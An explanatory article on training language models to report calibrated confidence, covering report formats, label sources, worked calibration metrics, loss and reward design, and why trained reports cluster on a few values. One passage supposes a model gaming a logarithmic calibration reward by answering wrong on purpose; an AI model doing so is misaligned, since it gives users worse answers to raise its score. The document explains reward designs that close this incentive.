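# How the output format of a trained self-report affects its generalization

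## What a trained self-report is and how to measure it

A self-report is an output in which a language model describes itself. The most common one is a confidence estimate, in which the model answers a question and gives the chance that its answer is right. Other self-reports state whether the model can answer a question at all, or which of two questions it is more likely to get right. People use confidence estimates to decide which answers to check, and software can use them to pass hard questions to a stronger model.

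Models that haven't been trained to report on themselves tend to do it badly. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) describes confidence scores that cluster at a few high values whether or not the answer is correct. Developers therefore train models to report better, which requires choosing a format: an ordinary number, a word, a newly invented token, or a reading taken from inside the model. The format may affect how accurate the reports remain on questions unlike those in training, and whether the training damages the model's existing abilities. Its effect is hard to isolate because developers who change the format usually change the training data or method too.

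### How a model writes and learns

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text from a fixed list, the vocabulary. The word "learning" can be one token or two, "learn" and "-ing", as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*; the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000 entries. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of these steps:

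$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

where $y_{<j}$ is the part of the answer already written. This is a probability of wording, and it can differ a great deal from the chance of being right. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) point out that the many phrasings of one correct answer have to share the probability, so that each phrasing may get little of it.

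A model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and a stack of layers transforms these vectors one layer at a time. The vectors are called hidden states. The final layer's hidden state at the last token determines the probabilities for the next token (*Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, 2025), and the component that converts it into those probabilities is the language-modelling head. A developer can attach a different head to the same hidden state, such as one that outputs a single score. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common use of a different head is in a reward model, which rates responses.

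In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with the desired responses and adjusts the model's weights to make each token of those responses more probable. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) calls this "no different from pre-training", the earlier phase in which the model learns from a huge body of text. In both phases, training on "The quick brown fox jumps" raises the probability of "jumps" after the first four words. To teach a self-report this way, the developer has to write the desired confidence into the response.

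Reinforcement learning does not need an example response to copy. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a rule scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring responses more probable. A common score for a confidence *p* with target *t* is −(*p* − *t*)², which is highest when *p* equals *t*. If this is the only reward, a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores as high as a right answer with a confidence of 1, as Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) describe in *CALIBER*. They therefore keep a separate reward for correct answers.

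Either method can change all the weights or use LoRA, which trains a small addition and leaves the original weights unchanged. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives the formula as *W′* = *W* + *γBA*, where *W* is an original weight matrix, *B* and *A* are narrow trainable matrices and *γ* is a constant. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096 and the inner width is 8, *B* and *A* together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with almost 16.8 million in *W*. The developer can remove the addition to restore the original model, but while the addition is active it alters the hidden states, so the model's answers can change along with its reports.

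### Four formats for one report

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra". It could report its confidence in any of these ways:

| Format | What the model produces | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric report | "Canberra. Confidence: 0.83" | The number in the text |
| Verbal category | "Canberra. Confidence: high" | The word, or the probability of that word |
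| Special token | "Canberra", then a new token that stands for "confident" | The token, or its probability |
| Head | "Canberra" | An added layer that turns a hidden state into 0.83 |

Numeric reports and verbal categories use tokens that appeared in the model's pre-training data. The categories form a fixed set, such as low, medium and high, or yes and no. A special token has no meaning before training. The developer adds it to the vocabulary with a starting vector, and the model learns from examples when to produce it. A head adds nothing to the text, so someone has to build software that displays its score or acts on it.

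Words and special tokens can also yield a fine-grained score, because the model assigns a probability to each option before it picks one. In one method that Kapoor and colleagues describe, the model judges its answer "True" or "False", and the score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of both words. If "True" has probability 0.60 and "False" 0.15, the score is 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. Someone who reads only the finished text sees the word "True" and cannot recover the score. Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, do the same calculation with a pair of special tokens, one for confident and one for unconfident.

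The timing of the report matters as much as its form. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) prints two prompts that make the difference plain. The first shows the model a problem, asks for the likelihood of solving it, and adds "Do not solve it at all". The second shows the problem with the model's answer and asks for the probability that this answer is correct. Finlay and colleagues write the two quantities as

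$$p_{\text{question}} = P(c=1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{answer}} = P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer, *x* is the question, *z* the model's reasoning and *ŷ* its answer. A model that names Canberra seven times in ten and Sydney the other three should report 0.7 before it answers, every time. Afterwards, an ideal report would be 1 for Canberra and 0 for Sydney. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave the two quantities names that are still in use: P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, and P(True) is the probability it assigns to one particular answer being correct.

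Some self-reports replace the answer. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, add a special token for abstaining. Given "Paris is the capital of", a model that was about to write "Germany" should produce this token instead. An ordinary phrase such as "I don't know" can serve the same purpose. Because an abstention can't be graded as an answer, Cohen and colleagues measure both precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall, the share of all questions it answers correctly. They need both because a model that abstains on almost every question can have high precision but answer too few questions to be useful.

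### Where the training labels come from

Nobody can look up the true probability that a model will be right, so the developer needs a stand-in.

The easiest label to obtain is the correctness of one answer, scored 1 or 0 against an answer key. Chuang and colleagues use it to decide which of their two tokens to append to each training answer. A single label can only be 1 or 0, but the labels for many similar answers average out to a probability.

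A developer can also sample many answers to the same question and calculate the fraction that are correct. Finlay and colleagues argue that this success rate suits a report made before answering, when no particular answer exists yet, and that the correctness of the single answer suits a report made afterwards.

Agreement among the samples can be measured without an answer key. The label is the share of samples that match the most frequent answer. This measures output consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. If a weaker model writes "Sydney" in eight samples out of ten and "Canberra" in two, its success rate is 0.2 but its agreement is 0.8. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, use an answer key to correct for this. They calculate how often the most frequent answer is right at each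 level of agreement and use that share as the label. If answers with an agreement of 0.8 are right 60% of the time, the label becomes 0.6, which is correct on average for answers with that level of agreement but still far too high for "Sydney".

Wang and colleagues average two of these sources, the question's success rate and the correctness of the individual answer. With the same ten samples, "Canberra" gets 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, and "Sydney" gets 0.1. So the wrong answer "Sydney" can be labeled 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 or 0.8, depending on the developer's method. If one study trains numbers on agreement and another trains special tokens on correctness, a difference between their results may have nothing to do with the format.

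### Calibration and ranking, worked by hand

A report is calibrated if, among the answers that get confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its reports do not help anyone pick out the wrong answers. Evaluators therefore also check whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

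Here are ten answers from an imaginary model, six right and four wrong.

| Confidence | Outcomes | Share right | Gap | Squared errors, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right, right, right, wrong | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | right, right, right, wrong | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | wrong, wrong | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect. It is computed by sorting the answers into bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weighting each gap by the bin's share of the answers. With each row as a bin, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.12.

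The Brier score doesn't require bins. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A right answer at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the total, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The ten squared errors add up to 1.68, which gives a score of 0.168, and the single mistake at 0.9 accounts for nearly half of it. A model that always reports 0.5 scores exactly 0.25, regardless of how many answers are right.

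AUROC measures only ranking. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one correct and one incorrect answer drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win. For example, six correct answers (three at 0.9 and three at 0.7) and four incorrect answers (at 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2) make 24 pairs. Each correct answer at 0.9 ties once and wins three times, for 3.5 wins. Each correct answer at 0.7 loses once, ties once and wins twice, for 2.5 wins. The total is 18 wins out of 24, an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for chance.

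If the model gives the same ten answers but reports 0.6 for every one, all ten fall into a single bin with an average confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.6, so the ECE drops to zero. This uninformative report would look better than the earlier one by ECE alone. But every pair is now a tie, so the AUROC drops to 0.5, and the Brier score worsens from 0.168 to 0.24.

The opposite problem is easier to fix. If the model halved its original confidences, to 0.45, 0.35 and 0.1, the order of the answers and the AUROC would stay the same, but the ECE would rise to 0.30. A developer can correct this after training with a rescaling fitted on held-out questions, whereas no rescaling can separate answers that all have the same score.

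Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. If the evaluator merges the 0.9 and 0.7 rows into one bin, the ECE of the original report falls from 0.12 to 0.08, because overconfidence in one row partly cancels underconfidence in the other. If every answer gets its own bin, the ECE is 0.32. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, so their figures may not be comparable with those of someone who bins differently. With verbal categories, someone must also assign a number to each word, such as "high", before computing ECE or a Brier score. AUROC needs only the order of the words, though a short list of categories produces many ties.

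The same answers illustrate how abstention affects precision and recall. If the model abstained on its two answers at 0.2, precision would rise from 0.6 to 0.75 and recall would stay at 0.6. If it also abstained on the four answers at 0.7, precision would stay at 0.75 and recall would fall to 0.3.

### Transfer and interference

Transfer is the extent to which a trained report keeps its quality under conditions that differ from training. The smallest change is a new wording, for example when a model trained on "How confident are you, from 0 to 1?" is asked "What are the odds that you got this right?" According to *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), most benchmarks use a single prompt template, which assumes that wording makes no difference.

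With a new kind of report, the model makes a different judgement about the same abilities. Steyvers and colleagues, for example, distinguish giving a number for one answer from choosing which of two questions the model is more likely to get right. With a new subject, the questions might move from trivia to medicine or law. With a new task, the model does a different sort of work, such as writing a program after training on trivia, and "correct" may mean that the program passes its tests. Many test sets change more than one of these at once. For example, a multiple-choice medical exam differs from short trivia questions in both subject and the form of the answer.

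Ranking and calibration don't always transfer together. Suppose accuracy falls from 60% to 30% on a new subject while the model's confidences stay in the same range. The ECE grows, but the AUROC can stay high if the model still gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

Interference occurs when training a model to self-report weakens a skill it already had. The model may get fewer answers right, write worse prose, or abstain on questions it used to answer correctly. Evaluators look for interference by running the same tests before and after training. Cohen and colleagues measure the abstention kind directly. They take the questions the original model answered correctly and calculate the share on which the trained model abstains. If the original model answered 60 questions correctly and the trained model abstains on 6 of them, the rate is 10%.

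Interference can also distort the confidence measures. ECE and AUROC are calculated from a model's reports on its own answers, so when training changes the answers, both measures can change even if the model is no better at judging them. An evaluator can avoid this by holding the answers fixed and comparing only the reports.

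## Training a model to state its confidence as a number

A numeric report is ordinary text, so a developer can train it much like any other output. The work has seven steps:

1. Sample the model's answers to a set of questions and grade them.
2. Turn the grades into target confidences.
3. Choose a scale, such as 0 to 9 or 0.00 to 1.00.
4. Decide whether the number comes before or after the answer.
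5. Choose a loss for supervised fine-tuning or a reward for reinforcement learning.
6. Train the model.
7. Inspect the distribution of the numbers it now writes.

In reinforcement learning, the sampling and grading happen during training. Most research has focused on the loss and the reward. The most common failure is that the model writes the same few numbers for nearly every answer, which can go unnoticed when calibration is measured only on average.

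### Samples and targets

The number of samples needed depends on the training target. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) needs only one graded answer per question, and 2,000 questions were enough. Wang and colleagues include each question's success rate in the target, so they sample 50 responses to each of 36,915 mathematics questions, about 1.8 million responses in all.

In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) sample 100 answers per question, merge those that differ only in punctuation or capitals, and count how often the model gives each one. To correct these frequencies, they fit an isotonic regression, a curve that never slopes downward, from frequency to the observed share of correct answers. They correct the frequency of every distinct answer, then train the model on its own answers with the corrected values attached as confidences. Steyvers and colleagues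 use a similar correction, but only for the most frequent answer.

The correction made a large difference for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from 2024, raising its AUROC on questions about social situations from 0.680 to 0.784. The correction preserves the order of the confidence values, so it cannot change AUROC by itself. AUROC probably changed because Hager and colleagues sort the corrected values into five equal bins before training, and the correction changes which answers share a bin. Their results come from verbal categories, since they write the bins as phrases from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", but the same procedure yields numbers if the developer skips the binning.

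To learn to state its confidence, a model needs examples of wrong answers with low confidence, but fine-tuning on a wrong answer also makes the model more likely to give that answer. When Hager and colleagues increased the number of wrong training answers per question from zero to three, the AUROC of Instruct-T5, a small model, rose from 0.723 to 0.757, but its accuracy fell from 53% to 45%. Accuracy did not drop in a related model that had already been trained on the same questions. Their main experiments use at most one wrong answer per question.

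### The scale

A scale from 0 to 100 has 101 values, but models that are prompted for their confidence without being trained to report it use few of them. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) prompted six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without training them. Each model used between 15 and 28 distinct values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were right. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cacioli as finding the same saturation in prompted open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

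Dai and Wang then varied the scale. They scored the reports with a ratio from signal detection theory that measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, adjusted for the difficulty of the task. All seven models in this test scored highest on a scale from 0 to 20, beating their scores on a scale from 0 to 100 by 0.03 to 0.08. Raising the lower limit to 60 clearly reduced the ratio, because the models kept their reports near 100 instead of spreading them over the new range. GPT-5.2's ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69. The models still favored round numbers when the limits were unusual. On a scale from 0 to 73, GPT-5.2 chose a multiple of five 77% of the time.

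Training can change these habits, so the best scale for a prompt may not be the best scale for a trained report. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on two scales, 0 to 9 and 0 to 100. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the finer scale did slightly better, with an ECE of 0.041 compared with 0.061 and an AUROC of 0.738 compared with 0.725. They did not try 0 to 20.

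The scale also determines how many tokens a number takes. Llama 3 encodes 83 as one token, while Qwen2.5 splits it into 8 and 3. A loss defined on one token is simplest to apply to single digits, and Li and colleagues use a scale of 0 to 9 for Qwen2.5.

### Before or after the answer

A confidence number stated before the answer can't take that answer into account, but it lets software send a hard question elsewhere before generating a long response. CoCA, a 2026 method from *Confidence Before Answering*, puts the number first. Finlay and colleagues' CALIBER covers numbers stated before and after the answer, with a different target for each.

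Li and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with the confidence number before the answer and after it. Averaged over five datasets, the reports after the answer had a higher AUROC (0.674 against 0.643) and a lower ECE (0.108 against 0.177). The AUROC gap was widest on grade-school mathematics (0.701 against 0.624), where the model can learn a lot about its chances of being right by working through the problem. However, they had trained the model to answer first and changed only the prompt to get the early reports. Those reports may be worse partly because the order was unfamiliar, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model trained on early reports would do.

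A model can also write about its uncertainty before it gives the number. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) train Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and then its confidence. When they told the trained model to skip the analysis, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its average response shrank from 249 tokens to 113. The model had always trained with the analysis, so some of the increase in error may come from the unfamiliar format.

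### Why cross-entropy ignores distance

Supervised fine-tuning normally uses cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target token. This loss doesn't depend on how close the model's other guesses are to the target. Suppose the target is 90 on a scale from 0 to 100, where each number is one token. Models A and B both give 90 a probability of 0.2, but A puts the other 0.8 on 80 and B puts it on 10. Both have a loss of −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Similarly, if the model writes 0.90 digit by digit, an 8 and a 1 in the first decimal place are equally wrong. A model can still learn from many examples that 80 and 90 belong to similar questions.

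Cross-entropy causes a second problem when each target is the grade of a single answer. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions of a certain kind, and the developer labels each right answer 100 and each wrong one 0. The loss is lowest when the model gives "100" a probability of 0.7 and "0" a probability of 0.3. These probabilities are accurate, but a model that writes its most probable token will write 100 every time. Cross-entropy therefore works better with targets that can take intermediate values, which is why developers sample so many answers. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on targets of only 0 and 1 and got a Brier score of 0.325 on mathematics. Targets that averaged each grade with the question's success rate lowered it to 0.177.

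### The tokenized Brier score

Li and colleagues replace cross-entropy with a loss that measures distance. At the position where the number belongs, they take the model's scores for the permitted number tokens, ignore the rest of the vocabulary, and rescale the result into probabilities that add up to 1. If $q_i$ is the probability of writing the number *i* on a scale from 0 to *N*, and *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

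$$\ell(q, z) = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \left(z - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

This is the Brier score the model would get on average if it picked its number at random from these probabilities. To see which probabilities minimize it, let *p* be the true chance that the answer is right. The expected squared error for reporting *i* is then

$$p\left(1-\frac{i}{N}\right)^2 + (1-p)\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^2 = p(1-p) + \left(\frac{i}{N} - p\right)^2$$

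The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for every number, so only the squared distance from *p* matters. The loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest to *p*, which is 67 if the true chance is 0.667. If the true chance is 0.90, Model A's expected loss is 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.098, and Model B's is 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.602.

The method doesn't need success rates estimated by sampling, because the grades average out to *p* inside the loss. Li and colleagues trained three models from 2024 on HotpotQA with LoRA, and training took about four minutes. Llama's ECE on that benchmark fell from 0.480 to 0.041, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell only from 0.631 to 0.421. The proof shows which report is best but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. The method also beat two earlier training methods on average, but those used different targets and amounts of data, so the comparison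 doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

Llama also needed an ordinary fine-tuning loss to keep its text close to the original model's. Without it, the model sometimes left out the confidence or repeated itself. This is likely because the tokenized Brier score compares number tokens only with one another, so it doesn't penalize the model for failing to write a number.

### The reinforcement-learning reward

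A reward for confidence alone does not discourage deliberate mistakes, so Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, adds a point for a correct answer:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where *c* is the reported confidence. A right answer at 0.9 earns 0.99, a wrong answer at 0.9 earns −0.81, and a wrong answer at 0 earns 0.

The same expansion as before shows why honest confidence pays. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the first term is worth *p* on average, and the second costs *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)². The expected reward is therefore

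$$E[R] = p - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the model earns the most on average by reporting *c* = *p*. Its average reward is then *p*², which grows with *p*, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, reporting 0.30 earns 0.09 on average and reporting 0.95 earns −0.33. A deliberately wrong answer earns at most 0, so an honest guess is still better.

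Other scoring rules also reward honest confidence, but some don't protect accuracy. The logarithmic score adds ln *c* for a right answer and ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. If it replaced the squared term, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average when the model reported its confidence honestly. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would still earn 0, so the model would do better by deliberately answering wrong. This happens whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues show that avoiding this problem requires a bounded scoring rule, such as the squared error.

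One experiment used reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some with the necessary paragraphs removed. The model's expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only for correct answers. The two models were about equally accurate (62.1% and 63.0%). RLCR also compared well with a separate classifier trained to judge the answers. On six other datasets, the RLCR model's ECE was 0.21, which is still large but lower than the 0.46 of the model trained only for correct answers.

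### Why the reports cluster on a few values

Wang and colleagues tested DCPO, another reinforcement-learning method, on the reading benchmark DROP and found a low ECE but poor ranking. The model was right 83% of the time, and its ECE was only 0.023 because its confidences were close to its overall accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.593, not far above chance.

A developer can catch this by plotting the reported confidences separately for right and wrong answers, and by calculating what share of the reports use the three most common values. Wang and colleagues also calculate an effective number of values. A model that uses four values equally often scores 4, and values it rarely uses add little to the score.

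The clustering begins before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the confidences were below 0.5, and wrong answers also got high confidences. After RLCR training, three values still made up about two thirds of Qwen3-8B's reports. The model solved 91% of the problems in one mathematics benchmark and 52% in a harder one, but its average confidence differed by only about 10 percentage points between the two.

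They explain this with the mathematics of the policy gradient, the direction in which reinforcement learning adjusts the model. A model gives each possible number a raw score, or logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. For a number *i* with logit $s_i$ and probability $\pi_i$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for reporting *i*, and *J* is the average reward over all the numbers the model might report. A number that is better than average gets a push upward, but the push is proportional to how often the model already uses it.

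Suppose a model can report only 0.95 or 0.30, and the true chance is 0.30. The squared-error part of the reward averages −0.21 if the model reports 0.30 and −0.6325 if it reports 0.95.

| Probability of reporting 0.30 | Average reward *J* | Advantage of 0.30 over *J* | Gradient towards 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.4213 | 0.2113 | 0.1056 |
| 0.01 | −0.6283 | 0.4183 | 0.0042 |

When the model reports 0.30 only 1% of the time, the advantage of 0.30 is nearly twice as large, but the gradient is about 25 times smaller, so training barely corrects the model's severe overconfidence. Wang and colleagues train on groups of eight responses per question, and a number with a probability of 1% would appear in only about one group in thirteen. The other groups would contain no example of 0.30 to reinforce.

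The push grows as 0.30 becomes more common, so by this argument, learning should be slow but not permanently blocked. The runs lasted 160 steps. The formula also treats each question separately, whereas a real network uses the same weights for all questions, so what it learns from one can carry over to another.

Measurements during training fit the explanation. With RLCR, CoCA and DCPO, the groups of eight contained fewer than 5.3 distinct confidence values on average. The ECE fell from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, while the AUROC fell from a little over 0.7 to between 0.64 and 0.68. Despite this clustering, the finished RLCR model had an AUROC of 0.824 across eight mathematics benchmarks, up from 0.719 before training.

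### Spreading the reports before reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning to teach the model to use the whole confidence scale. The reinforcement learning reward stays the same.

Its targets give equal weight to the question's success rate and the response's own grade, so every right answer gets a higher target than every wrong one. With 50 samples, a right answer to a question the model gets right only once has a target of 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.51, while a wrong answer to a question it gets right all but once has a target of 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.49. If the success rate had a weight of 0.75, these targets would be 0.265 and 0.735, and the wrong answer would have the higher one.

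Many questions are so easy or so hard that all 50 responses get the same grade, and 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1. Training on these would replace one cluster of reports with two others, at 0 and 1. CalibSFT therefore draws 349 responses for each of 100 target values. This balancing cut the share of reports at the extremes from 76% to 14%. It also lowered the AUROC slightly, from 0.817 to 0.799, so the argument for balancing depends on how it affects later training. The test ended before reinforcement learning and did not measure that effect directly.

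The model trains on the reasoning, the answer and the confidence number when its answer is right, but only on the number when its answer is wrong. It therefore learns to give low confidence to its mistakes without learning to repeat them. The loss averages the reasoning and the confidence separately and gives them equal weight, because otherwise the few digits of the confidence number would have almost no effect beside thousands of reasoning tokens. When Wang and colleagues trained on every token of every response without this weighting, the AUROC was 0.617. Adding the weighting raised it to 0.767, and leaving out the wrong reasoning and answers raised it to 0.799.

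CalibSFT improved the average ECE and AUROC of all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried, and it also helped RLCR when the model reported in integers or words. These are the results for RLCR with two-decimal numbers:

| Test questions | Measure | RLCR alone | CalibSFT, then RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | ECE | 0.145 | 0.086 |
| Mathematics | AUROC | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| Mathematics | Share of the top three values | 68% | 21% |
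| General | ECE | 0.312 | 0.182 |
| General | AUROC | 0.694 | 0.713 |
| General | Share of the top three values | 66% | 10% |

On general questions, the reports became far more varied, but the AUROC rose by only 0.019, and CalibSFT without reinforcement learning lowered it from 0.657 to 0.612. More varied reports therefore don't necessarily separate correct answers from errors any better. The method also changes the model's calibration along with its range of numbers, so the improvement doesn't prove that clustering was the only obstacle.

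The fine-tuning takes about 9 GPU-hours, compared with 127 for RLCR. Sampling 50 responses per question takes another 147 GPU-hours, more than RLCR, but a developer can reuse the samples for other training runs on the same model. Sampling 10 responses per question instead takes about 32 GPU-hours, with targets in steps of 0.05 instead of 0.01.

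## Training a model to state its confidence in words or categories

To train a model to report its confidence in words, a developer can collect the same samples, grades and target confidences as for numerical reports. The developer then chooses a set of phrases, assigns each one a probability or a range, replaces every target with the matching phrase, and trains the model. When the model answers a new question, someone has to convert its phrase back into a probability. If this conversion doesn't match the one used in training, an accurate report can look inaccurate.

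### Choosing the phrases and reading them back

Developers often take the ranges from studies of how people understand the phrases. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, use a survey, while Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, use a meta-analysis of earlier studies. Their tables disagree about some ordinary words:

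| Phrase | Chaudhry and colleagues | Eikema and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1.00 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Likely | 0.75–0.86 | 0.55–0.70 |
| Unlikely | 0.18–0.39 | 0.20–0.30 |
| Impossible | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.10 |

Suppose a model learns "likely" from the second table and is right 62% of the time when it writes the word. An evaluator who uses the midpoint of the first table would read the word as 80% and find the model overconfident by 18 percentage points.

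Software that can see the model's token probabilities has another option. It can average the values of all the phrases, weighted by the probability of each:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_k q_k v_k$$

where $q_k$ is the probability of phrase *k* and $v_k$ is its value. Take low, medium and high with values of 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the score is 0.67. If it gives them 0, 0.1 and 0.9, the score is 0.80. The model would most likely write "high" both times, so a reader of the text would see no difference. Single-token categories are easiest to read this way. "Very likely" and "very unlikely" begin with the same token, so the software has to calculate the probability of each whole phrase.

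The training loss affects whether these probabilities hold any information beyond the chosen word. Cross-entropy is lowest when each word's probability matches how often similar training answers had that label. The tokenized Brier score, which Li and colleagues define over a predefined set of confidence tokens, is lowest when all the probability is on the best single token, so if a model minimized it perfectly, the probabilities would add no information beyond that token.

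### Yes or no

The smallest useful set has two categories. After the model answers, the developer asks it whether the answer is correct and calculates the same kind of score as with "True" and "False":

$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

Training needs only one graded answer per question, with "Yes" as the target for a right answer and "No" for a wrong one. If answers of a certain kind are right with probability *p*, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of *s*, the expected cross-entropy is −*p* ln *s* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *s*). This is lowest when *s* = *p*, the true chance of being right. As with numeric reports trained on 0 and 100, the written word shows only the more probable option, but the model's probability for "Yes" still shows how likely the answer is to be right.

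An early comparison of two formats had mixed results. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 on addition and subtraction, either to judge its answers true or false or to state its confidence as a percentage. On multiplication and division, the true-or-false version had the better (lower) Brier score, 0.117 against 0.155. On questions with several correct answers, the percentage version did better, 0.220 against 0.337. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the true-or-false version was trained on whether each answer was correct, and the percentage version on GPT-3's average accuracy for each type of problem.

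### Fine-tuning on uncertainty phrases

Chaudhry and colleagues trained two sizes of Google's Gemini 1.0, with and without earlier instruction tuning. They sampled four answers per question and asked the model whether each was true or false. They corrected the scores with an isotonic regression, fitted on 2,000 questions from the trivia set TriviaQA or 1,000 from AmbigQA, and converted them to phrases expressing confidence. They capped the number of examples per score range to keep common phrases from dominating, which left between 7,590 and 12,556 training examples for TriviaQA, depending on the model.

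The trained models' phrases were well calibrated on 7,993 held-out TriviaQA questions and 898 from AmbigQA. The test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, so these results are weak evidence of transfer. The method also depends on the model's initial self-assessment being usable. Chaudhry and colleagues left out TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, because the true-or-false scores were still too poorly calibrated after correction.

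They also tried putting the phrase before, inside or after the answer. Calibration was best with the phrase after the answer, perhaps because an earlier phrase can influence which answer the model writes.

More recent work has trained models to choose confidence phrases based on how well their sampled answers agree. Eikema and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and attached one of nine phrases to each answer, based on how few of the other samples contradicted it. They measured faithfulness, which is how closely the certainty expressed in the text matches the consistency of the model's answers. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 means no relationship. Training raised the score of OLMo2 13B, an open model, from 0.52 to 0.78 with phrases woven into the sentence and to 0.73 with phrases added at the end. The earlier result on placement was the opposite, but the two studies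 used different models and labels. Faithfulness also doesn't measure accuracy, so a consistently wrong answer can still get a perfect score.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) used freer language in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They sorted 200 questions into five levels by how much Qwen3-8B's sampled answers differed in meaning, then trained the model on 8,000 sentences that GPT-5 and other large models had written at the matching levels. On NQ-Open, a set of general factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73 and the ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.28. On SimpleQA, the harder set that supplied the training questions, the AUROC rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, below the 0.66 achieved by telling the untrained model to hedge when unsure.

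The training sentences contained the correct answers instead of Qwen's own, so they included no examples of doubt about Qwen's actual mistakes. A refusal also counts as zero confidence in the AUROC, so part of the gain could come from more refusals.

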